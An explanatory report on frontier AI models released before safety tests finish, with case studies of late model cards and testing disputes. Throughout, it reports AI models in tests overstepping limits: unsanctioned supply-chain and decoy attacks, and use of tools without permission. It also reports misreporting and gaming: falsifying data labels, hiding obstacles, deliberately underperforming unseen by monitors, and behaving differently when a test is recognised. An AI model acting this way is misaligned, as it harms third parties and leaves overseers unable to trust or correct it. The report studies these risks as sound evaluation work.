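# Releasing AI systems before their safety evaluations are complete

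## What does it mean to release an AI system before its evaluations are complete?

Releasing an AI system before its evaluations are complete means giving people outside the developer access to it while some of the safety tests planned for that release are unfinished. A safety evaluation tests what harmful things a system can do, tends to do, or will do when someone tries to get around its protections. A release can be anything from access for a few vetted partners to a public launch. A developer that releases early usually relies on limiting access at first and changing the system if a later test finds a problem.

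Weapons buyers call the same choice concurrency, which means overlapping production with development and testing. A government that orders aircraft before test flights end, as the United States did with the F-35 fighter, gets them sooner but accepts that it may have to rebuild some it already owns.

### From training to release

The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides their development into stages that often overlap. Developers first collect and clean training data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower examples and rewards for good outputs,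 typically alternating between training and testing until it meets their specifications. Testing therefore starts long before release, and the model keeps changing between tests.

Post-training produces a model, but people use a system, which joins one or more models to other components, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful text. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system. Many systems also include scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan ahead and use tools. A filter can make the system safer than the model inside it, while scaffolding can make the system more capable than the model was when testers examined it alone.

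The developer's own staff often get a new model first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on in-house use than about how they decide on public release. OpenAI gave one recent account in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public report on the safety tests and safeguards for Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. The company required behavioural tests of Astra models before in-house use, then restricted the models for an initial period before staff could use them widely as coding agents.

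In-house use and testing also carry dangers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test in July 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued afterwards that public release is no longer the most important barrier, because a capable model with the wrong aims could already do harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training for that reason.

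Outside testing now mostly happens just before launch. OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* lists voluntary testing arrangements between the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and five developers: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK AI Security Institute and private firms also evaluate frontier models. Much of this work depends on the developers' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side".

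To decide whether to release a product, an organisation following the standard procedure that Ziosi and colleagues describe compares the risk it has found with criteria it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the risk again, and it releases the product only once the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes roughly this course. The company first judged that Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, its own set of rules for dangerous models. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. On September 1 it announced that Astra did meet the threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers and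 outside software developers were due to get access within days (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

OpenAI set the threshold in this case and judged whether the safeguards were good enough, which is normal for the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

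### What the tests measure

Some evaluations test for dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can count as Critical by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and turning them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that ask for attacks on known flaws, and the model scored 100%. The company worried that Astra had seen this material in training, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both. A capability evaluation can expand after it starts because one result may raise a doubt that requires another test to settle.

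Other tests measure how a model tends to behave when it has several options. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted decoy targets in the surrounding test equipment, where a model could cheat instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards and at the highest reasoning setting, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI said that a zero rate on two decoys is limited evidence about other tasks.

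Other tests measure the strength of safeguards. Testers try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, or hide hostile instructions in material that the model will read. More attempts make a failure more likely. If a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A safeguard that stops 99% of attacks therefore has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems by attacking them, used data from 1,810 hidden-instruction attacks to estimate the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts per scenario at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

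Results from one kind of evaluation are hard to interpret without results from the others. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both correctly answered 70 to 75% of a set of questions on hazardous chemistry. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Judged by the capability test alone, the two models would have seemed equally dangerous. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they instead measured capability with questions mild enough to pass the filters.

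### What "complete" means

Safety testing has no natural end point, so evaluations can only be complete relative to a plan. They are complete for a release when the developer has the results of every test that its own framework or the law calls for before that release, and those tests covered the version and set-up that the plan specifies.

Most plans come from the developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Many of the rules in these frameworks are conditional. For instance, if a model could meaningfully help novices make weapons of mass destruction, the developer must add stronger security and controls on use. Some of the other plans come from law. Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Ziosi and colleagues,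 signatories are asked to give their reasons for going ahead with a release.

Under this definition, a plan that requires little testing is easy to complete. In the versions that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares, Nvidia's framework covers persuasion and manipulation, while OpenAI's covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A release without any test for manipulation could therefore be complete by OpenAI's rules and incomplete by Nvidia's. A critic of a release should make clear whether the objection is that the developer didn't follow its plan or that the plan wasn't good enough.

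### Six kinds of incompleteness

In the clearest case, the developer releases a system without having run a relevant test. In internal testing, OpenAI noticed Astra agents communicating with other agents that worked for the same user in the same coding tool. It wrote in the system card that none of its measurements captured how prone the agents were to do this, and that it would keep developing such tests. Nothing in the card suggests that the Preparedness Framework required such a test before release, so its absence is better read as a gap in the plan than as a breach of it.

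A developer can also cut a test short. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they had far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. A shortened test still produces a score, but readers can't tell from the score alone how much the testers left untried.

Training and testing alternate, so a developer may have run some tests on an earlier version than the one it releases. Late changes can matter even when they look harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable versions. A developer that made such a change after its last safety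 test would be releasing a model whose behaviour it had not examined.

An evaluation can also be incomplete because it tests only the bare model, which will later run inside a stronger product. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have, so the test can understate what the product can do. Developers also keep releasing products after they release the model. OpenAI published Astra's system card on September 3 and added an appendix on September 29 about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A model's behavior in a single coding task is weak evidence of how an always-on agent will behave, so the product needs its own tests.

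Outside testers may still be working on launch day even if the developer has finished its own evaluations. Axios reported that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testing groups, and that its usage limits stop them from running large or thorough evaluations in the time they have. Whether the evaluations count as incomplete depends on whether the plan requires the outside testers' results before the developer decides to release.

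Finally, a developer may finish a test but not publish the details. Meta claimed to have tested Llama 3.1 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Bowen and colleagues found only a vague statement that the company had detected no meaningful uplift for malicious actors. The testing may have been thorough, but nobody outside Meta could check it.

For this reason, a missing report does not prove that a test was never run. The same researchers found no reported safety evaluation for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The record would look the same whether the company had tested nothing or had tested carefully and kept the results to itself. Telling these cases apart requires a statement from the developer or access to its files. Published results can also be wrong. On September 22, nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the model's scores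 on a health benchmark because of a misconfiguration in its earlier runs.

### What finished tests leave open

A developer that completes every test in a good plan will still miss some harms. People use general-purpose systems in more ways than any tester can list, and small changes in wording can get around safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who did this by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Some models also detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

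Testing can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. By the formula above, the failure has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 conversations, but it would occur about a hundred times in a service that handles ten million. More testing reduces this uncertainty slowly and never removes it, which is why developers keep collecting evidence after release.

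Some uncertainty remains at every release, however careful the developer is. If that were enough to make an evaluation incomplete, no evaluation would ever be complete. An evaluation is incomplete when a planned test has not been done. The developer or a legislator had already decided that the question needed an answer before anyone outside got access, and a known amount of further work would have answered it.

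## Which AI models were released with safety tests shortened, missing or unreported?

Most of what the public knows about early releases comes from comparing a model's release date with the date on its system card, and from checking the card for expected tests. Testers seldom talk about how much time they had. The known cases are therefore mostly late or missing reports, and confirmed cases of missing tests are much rarer.

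### Shortened testing at OpenAI

The best-known account of shortened testing is the April 2025 Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. It reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, compared with months for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. The article's sources, most of them unnamed, blamed competition between AI companies.

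OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. That explains some of the change. A computer can put thousands of set questions to a model overnight, and the weeks saved this way shouldn't be counted as lost safety. But automation does less to speed up the work of experts who spend weeks trying attacks that no existing test covers.

The same article included a complaint that OpenAI had run some tests on earlier checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and then released a later one. OpenAI answered that the two were basically identical. They may have been, but outsiders could not compare them.

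The testers who spoke to Axios fifteen months later described similar time pressure. Both articles rely on what people told reporters, and system cards seldom include the number of days testers had. It's reasonable to believe testing time fell, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, on February 2, 2025, for subscribers to its most expensive plan. It published the system card, with the tool's risk ratings, 23 days later, on February 25, as it opened the tool to cheaper plans. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had done safety testing and its Preparedness evaluations before the first launch. If so, it had finished the tests by launch but had not yet published the results.

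Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. When Fortune (2025) asked why, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published one. Fortune pointed out that at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments.

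Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, 22 days after releasing the model. It defended the delay by saying that the model was still an experimental or preview version and that full documentation would follow when it became generally available. In the card, Google promised a detailed technical report after general release and described a separate report on dangerous capabilities as "coming soon", so even the late card left out the results most relevant to severe harm. The defence is weak on this point because a preview label warns customers that the product may be unreliable but doesn't stop anyone from misusing it.

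The label also caused confusion about which model the card described. Google released another version in May and, in a footnote to the revised card, renamed the March model "Experimental" so that "Preview" could refer to the new one. Someone who read the April card and then used the May version would have been relying on evidence about a different model.

Kevin Bankston, an AI governance specialist, saw a similar problem in Google's promise to publish a full safety report "once per model family". He wrote on X that Google might no longer report separate results for versions it had trained further for coding or cybersecurity, although these can behave very differently from the original. Fortune reported his criticism and added that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's and that safety experts had criticised it too.

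OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model". This reasoning makes some sense, because a weaker model probably adds little new ability to do harm if the company already sells a more capable one and has tested it. The argument is less convincing for behaviour and safeguards, because a weaker model may be easier to jailbreak or more likely to help with a dangerous request, and tests of the stronger model would not reveal that.

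Elon Musk's company xAI had the year's longest delay between releasing a model and publishing its model card. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and the card is dated August 20, six weeks later. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the launch reckless because xAI had published nothing about its safety testing. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. He published no results with his reply, so the dispute remained unresolved until the card appeared.

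In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried to compare developers more systematically with a table, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), of what seven developers had reported about one model each. The institute campaigns for much stricter control of advanced AI and organised the 2023 open letter that asked companies to pause their largest training runs, so it is likely to grade developers strictly. It counted more than ten evaluations of biological and chemical risks for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, including a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. It rated Google's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed and, like Bowen and colleagues, found nothing for DeepSeek's R1. The table's entries refer to published documents, so readers can check them.

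By the following spring, xAI was reporting a wider range of tests. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, assesses malicious use and loss of control, and measures the model's abilities in weapons-related science, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro. Pro is slower and far more expensive, and OpenAI sells it to people who want the best possible performance on complex tasks. The system card released with them covered only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that Pro was probably the world's best model for several risky kinds of work, and that OpenAI had released it without any public safety evaluation.

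The critics based their claim that Pro was better on ordinary benchmarks. On BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure facts on the web, Pro scored 89.3%, against 85.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 84.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, Pro scored 83.3%, Gemini 77.1% and Claude 68.8%. Gemini did slightly better than Pro on a difficult exam taken without tools. The critics inferred from these results that Pro would also lead on tests of virology and biological research, though they had no scores for those tests.

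They wrote that OpenAI might have tested Pro privately, but they would bet significant money that the company had not run any tests as thorough as those reported for Thinking. They also thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters for weapons-related requests protect the models it hosts.

The critics found the problem by accident. While evaluating another company's model, they spent $6,000 running LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, on GPT-5.2 Pro when they had meant to use GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did noticeably better. On questions about scientific figures, it performed about as well without tools as Opus 4.6 did with them. The critics looked for an official result to compare and found none. *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published by OpenAI, introduced GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking but not Pro. The critics estimate that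 GPT-5.2 Pro was the best available model for some sensitive biology tasks for at least eight weeks, until Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February.

Readers then corrected them on two points, and they put the correction at the top of the article. Pro versions had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro in 2025, and other people had already complained about it. More importantly, Pro was probably Thinking with scaffolding that runs several attempts at once and picks the best answer, rather than a separate model.

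If the correction is right, the complaint becomes that OpenAI tested the model and then sold it inside a stronger product. The product can be much stronger than the model alone. Suppose a model completes a task in 20% of attempts. If the product's software makes ten independent attempts and selects a correct one whenever there is one, the chance of success is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. Real attempts are not fully independent and the selection is imperfect, so the true gain is smaller.

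When OpenAI released o3-pro, it referred users to the existing card for o3 because both used the same underlying model. One commenter on the article inferred from this that OpenAI generally assumes its own scaffolding cannot add a new danger, because safety tests of the underlying model should already establish that it is safe even inside scaffolding built by someone malicious.

The rule is sound only if the testers gave the underlying model about as much computation as Pro uses. Customers can approximate Pro by asking Thinking the same question many times and having a model choose among the answers. Testers who did not try this would have underestimated the capabilities of both products.

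OpenAI had made an exception for GPT-5 in August 2025, when it also ran its biological evaluations on the Pro version. It explained in the system card that parallel attempts can raise scores on some tests and that the underlying model was close to the framework's "High" threshold for biology. A modest gain near a threshold can change which safeguards the company must apply, but once a model counts as High, a better score changes nothing under the framework unless it approaches Critical.

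By that logic, whether GPT-5.4 Pro needed its own tests depended on how close GPT-5.4 Thinking was to the next threshold. Mahajan and the co-author said they could not verify whether OpenAI should have tested Pro again, or whether it had done so without publishing the results. After the correction, they can still fault OpenAI for not explaining its decision, but they have not shown that Pro went untested. OpenAI seems to have at least partly addressed the complaint in its next system card, for GPT-5.5, which described how the company evaluated GPT-5.5 Pro, according to a summary by the website 4o4-ai.

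### Release-day reporting in autumn 2026

The delays of 2025 had largely disappeared by autumn 2026, at least for the flagship models of the biggest American developers.

| Model | Release | Date on the system card | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 |
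| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026 (selected partners); October 13, 2026 (general) | October 13, 2026 | 13; 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 17, 2026 | November 17, 2026 | 0 |

Argon's position in the table depends on what counts as a release. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reported that Google began releasing the model on September 30 to selected cybersecurity partners, whom it vets through its Fairwind programme. Google opened general access on October 13, the date that Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives for Argon's card. The page lists only the latest date for each card, so Google may have shown partners or the public an earlier version. If it didn't, the first outside users had the model for 13 days before a public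 safety report existed. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reported that Fairwind gives vetted defenders a version without the cyber guardrails.

Google published far more about Argon than it had about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Argon's model card is 14 pages long, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217, with sections on outside testing and on whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests. Google wrote in the report that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching thresholds for helping cyberattackers and for supplying dangerous biological information. It also could not rule out a third threshold, for evading human oversight. The uncertainty came from the test results rather than from unfinished testing, and Google added safeguards in response.

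Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of system cards in his newsletter and worries about catastrophic risk, welcomed the length of Google's report but found parts of it hard to use because many scores lacked the context needed to interpret them. He also complained that Google switched which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead.

Google openly began releasing its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, before it had finished testing the model's safeguards. It gave a small group of cybersecurity defenders access on October 28. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reported in *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* that Google would extend access to more partners as it assessed its protections against misuse, and would keep adjusting those protections while the partners tested the model. Google opened general access on November 10, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini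 4 Carbon is now available*.

OpenAI had been similarly open earlier in 2026, when it wrote in the system card for the preview of its GPT-5.6 models that it would continue testing while it worked with partners towards a broader release. It already treated the three models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and had put safeguards in place for both. Google's customers in March 2025 had no document from which to learn that testing was still going on.

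OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17 with some work unfinished, but that work concerned a threshold that the company did not think the models had reached. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, rated both models High for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI said it was beginning to prepare for a model that would count as Critical in biology and was developing four scenarios for a closer analysis of the dangers. The framework did not require that analysis at the High level, so its absence did not make this release incomplete.

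The card included results from several outside groups, not all of which agreed with OpenAI's. The company's own biology tests found little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz inferred that the new Astra probably recognised some tests and held back, and OpenAI did report more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. He also noticed that OpenAI had edited the card on launch day to soften a passage about AI self-improvement.

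METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Anthropic also offers the model with stricter safeguards as Fable 5.2. The released model should be able to do less, so a test of the early version is more likely to overestimate its dangerous abilities than to miss them. But the test provides little evidence about whether the later changes affected how the model behaves.

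A second dispute concerned Anthropic's conclusion about how much the model sped up its own research. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI systems that double the pace of its AI research. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic said it did not believe its internal use of the model had this effect. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3, though that figure was for a newer internal model.

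The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and that it had not observed the speed-up from current models. Mowshowitz thinks Mythos 5.2 itself should have counted, because the policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects the speed-up. Either way, people who relied on the card alone would have missed the decision.

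### What outsiders cannot see

A card published on release day shows that the developer had written a report by then, but not how long the testers worked or whether they could have found more with another month. A late card doesn't necessarily mean that the tests were late or skipped. Google and Hendrycks both said that tests had taken place before release, and nothing in the public record contradicts them.

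Comparing model cards doesn't settle which safety tests were shortened, missing or unreported. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that developers often test different things, and that two companies reporting the same benchmark may have used different versions, tools or settings.

The record also leaves out models that were never released. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, its head of safety systems told CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The decision became public after the Wall Street Journal reported it. If another developer quietly drops a model after a bad test result, outsiders will probably never hear of it, and a list of released models only will make testing look less effective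 than it is. A developer that skips a test can also escape notice by never mentioning it.

Determining whether a particular model's safety tests were shortened or missing would require a dated record of each test, including the exact model version and the time spent testing. In a statement to Fortune in April 2025, Google named two broad types of evaluation but gave no dates or results for either.

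## What does more testing time find?

A developer that stops testing early doesn't learn what the remaining weeks would have found. The best evidence of what it misses comes from cases where testing continued, either because the developer held a model back or because outside testers kept working after launch.

A GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times, for its April 2025 article on shortened testing, that dangerous capabilities had surfaced only about two months into the work. Testers with only a few days would have missed them. This account relies on one person's memory. The article also didn't say what the capabilities were, so readers can't tell whether they were hard to bring out or the testers simply tried the right thing late. A team with today's automated tools might have found them sooner.

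Testers can use extra time to repeat existing tests or build new ones. Repeating a test gives them a better chance of seeing rare behaviour. Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which the model could falsify data labels. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had stopped at 100 runs of Astra too, it would have had about a 16% chance of seeing the behaviour, since 1 − 0.9983<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.16. For a 95% chance, it would have needed about 1,760 runs.

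Apollo's testing period lasted only three days, so repeating tests depends more on computing capacity and good access than on having weeks to work. That partly supports OpenAI's argument that automation can shorten testing without much loss. New tests take longer, because somebody has to think of a possible failure, build a setting in which it could happen and check that the setting works.

### The British study of GPT-6 Astra

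The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a new test of this kind after an accident of its own. In the summer of 2026, to compare two cyber ranges (simulated computer networks for hacking exercises), it ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. AISI found that some of its AI agents had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations.

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often OpenAI's models would do something similar. They used a language model to write 100 scenarios. In most of them, the tested model was partway through a hard hacking exercise, its earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The instructions listed the permitted targets, which did not include the public internet. Other AI models simulated the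 outside world, including the people who maintain open-source software, so the tested model could not harm anything real.

The researchers ran each scenario five times and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block harmful hacking. They recorded how far each run went towards a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that the real target uses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports complete attack rates of 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs reached their limit while the model was stuck on an early step, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

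Clearer instructions greatly reduced the most serious kind of attack. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often in early tests, it carried out such an attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, the count fell to 4 of 49. Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs on these scenarios. The same automated reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval.

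AISI published the study on September 28, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI knew about the problem when it released the model. AISI had tested Astra beforehand, and OpenAI included the early results in the system card of September 3. At that point AISI had counted out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, and was still doing follow-up experiments.

The extra weeks therefore changed the estimate rather than revealing a new flaw. AISI used them to make the simulation more realistic, for example by giving the AI that ran it better tools and more chances to correct its mistakes. AISI also improved its methods for spotting when Astra had noticed that the setting was artificial. Because the test had changed, the rise from 12% to 29% doesn't mean that Astra got worse. But someone who relied on the launch-day figure could have thought the behaviour much less common than AISI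 later found it to be.

OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. Astra never attacked in the decoy test. The company also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools, and its monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's. Both sets of results can be right, because OpenAI sampled ordinary work while AISI wrote scenarios to provoke one particular failure. Another month of replaying coding tasks would probably not have revealed that failure to OpenAI.

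AISI could not establish why Astra attacked. The model sometimes justified an attack on the grounds that the target was simulated. In some cases it had correctly spotted an error in the simulation, but in others its evidence was wrong, as when it declared a 64-character code fake because it had counted 63 characters. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Souly and colleagues concluded that awareness of the simulation may explain part of the result, but they still found the behaviour worrying because the model had broken its instructions.

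### The model OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026, is the clearest public case of internal tests stopping a release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always report its actions accurately. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that it used outside tools and services without asking.

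Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in her team's work. A model that gives up too easily is not very useful, but one that persists past obstacles may also cross limits it shouldn't. She told CBS News that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at avoiding "laziness". A developer that measured only persistence would have counted the model as an improvement.

Engadget reported that OpenAI would look for the root cause and use further training to reward the right behaviour, while keeping the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. Seven weeks after announcing that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2. According to the new system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. That resembles one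 of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's statement about the shelved model included no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fault the additional training removed.

The case shows that a developer can find a behavioural flaw before release if the flaw is fairly common and the developer already has a test for it. It provides less evidence about testing time, because OpenAI has not said how long its testers took to find the flaw.

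### Whether testers have the right version

The version tested can matter more than the length of the test. The early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that METR examined in autumn 2026 was better at AI research than the released model, so if METR misjudged the released model's dangerous abilities, it probably overestimated them.

Even long testing can underestimate a model if testers have an earlier, weaker version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, is dated April 7, 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes an "early" internal checkpoint of that model from a much stronger April version, which Anthropic gave to its Project Glasswing partners. Epoch put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. Testers who had spent months on the early checkpoint would still have underestimated what the partners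 received, and a few days with the final version would have been a useful check.

More testing probably wouldn't have settled the dispute over whether Mythos 5.2 met Anthropic's threshold for speeding up AI research. METR had made its estimate before the system card appeared, and the disagreement was largely about how to apply the threshold and which model it covered.

Outside reviewers can also use their time to check a developer's reasoning. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. Anthropic shared unpublished material for the review, and METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Additional runs of the model would not have exposed that weakness. The finding isn't evidence that the risk was high.

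### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness limits what testers can learn from more testing time. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, extra runs won't correct the difference between its test results and its behaviour in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.2 × 5%, or 1%. Ten times as many runs will make their estimate more precise, but it will still be about 1%.

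When Apollo Research tested Astra at the second-highest reasoning setting it used, the model wrote in 41.1% of samples that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo warned that, because of this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour it had found were not substantial evidence either way about the model's aims. A longer testing period would not have removed the doubt caused by Astra's awareness that it might be in a test.

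OpenAI tried to correct for models' awareness of being tested in its replayed coding tasks. Astra showed signs of this awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the correction covers only suspicions that a model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately do badly on a test without the company's monitors noticing.

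Awareness of being tested increased again in GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz argues that, unless OpenAI changes course, future versions will always detect when they are being tested. Two releases are weak evidence for that forecast, but the trend suggests that longer testing may not solve the problem.

Awareness of being tested may also make a model look more dangerous. Astra may have attacked more often in AISI's test because it thought the victims were imaginary, in which case 29% would overstate the danger in real use. Testers who don't know the direction of the error can't adjust the score to correct it. They can use extra time to build more realistic tests, as AISI did, but they may have to repeat this for every model.

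### Models that outgrow the test

A good test can also stop being informative soon after it is ready. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would breach it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

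Twelve successes out of 12 suggest, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate on this network is above about 78%. They don't show how much harder a network would have to be to stop the model. AISI described the result as a minimum. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI also cautioned against applying it directly to real companies, because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

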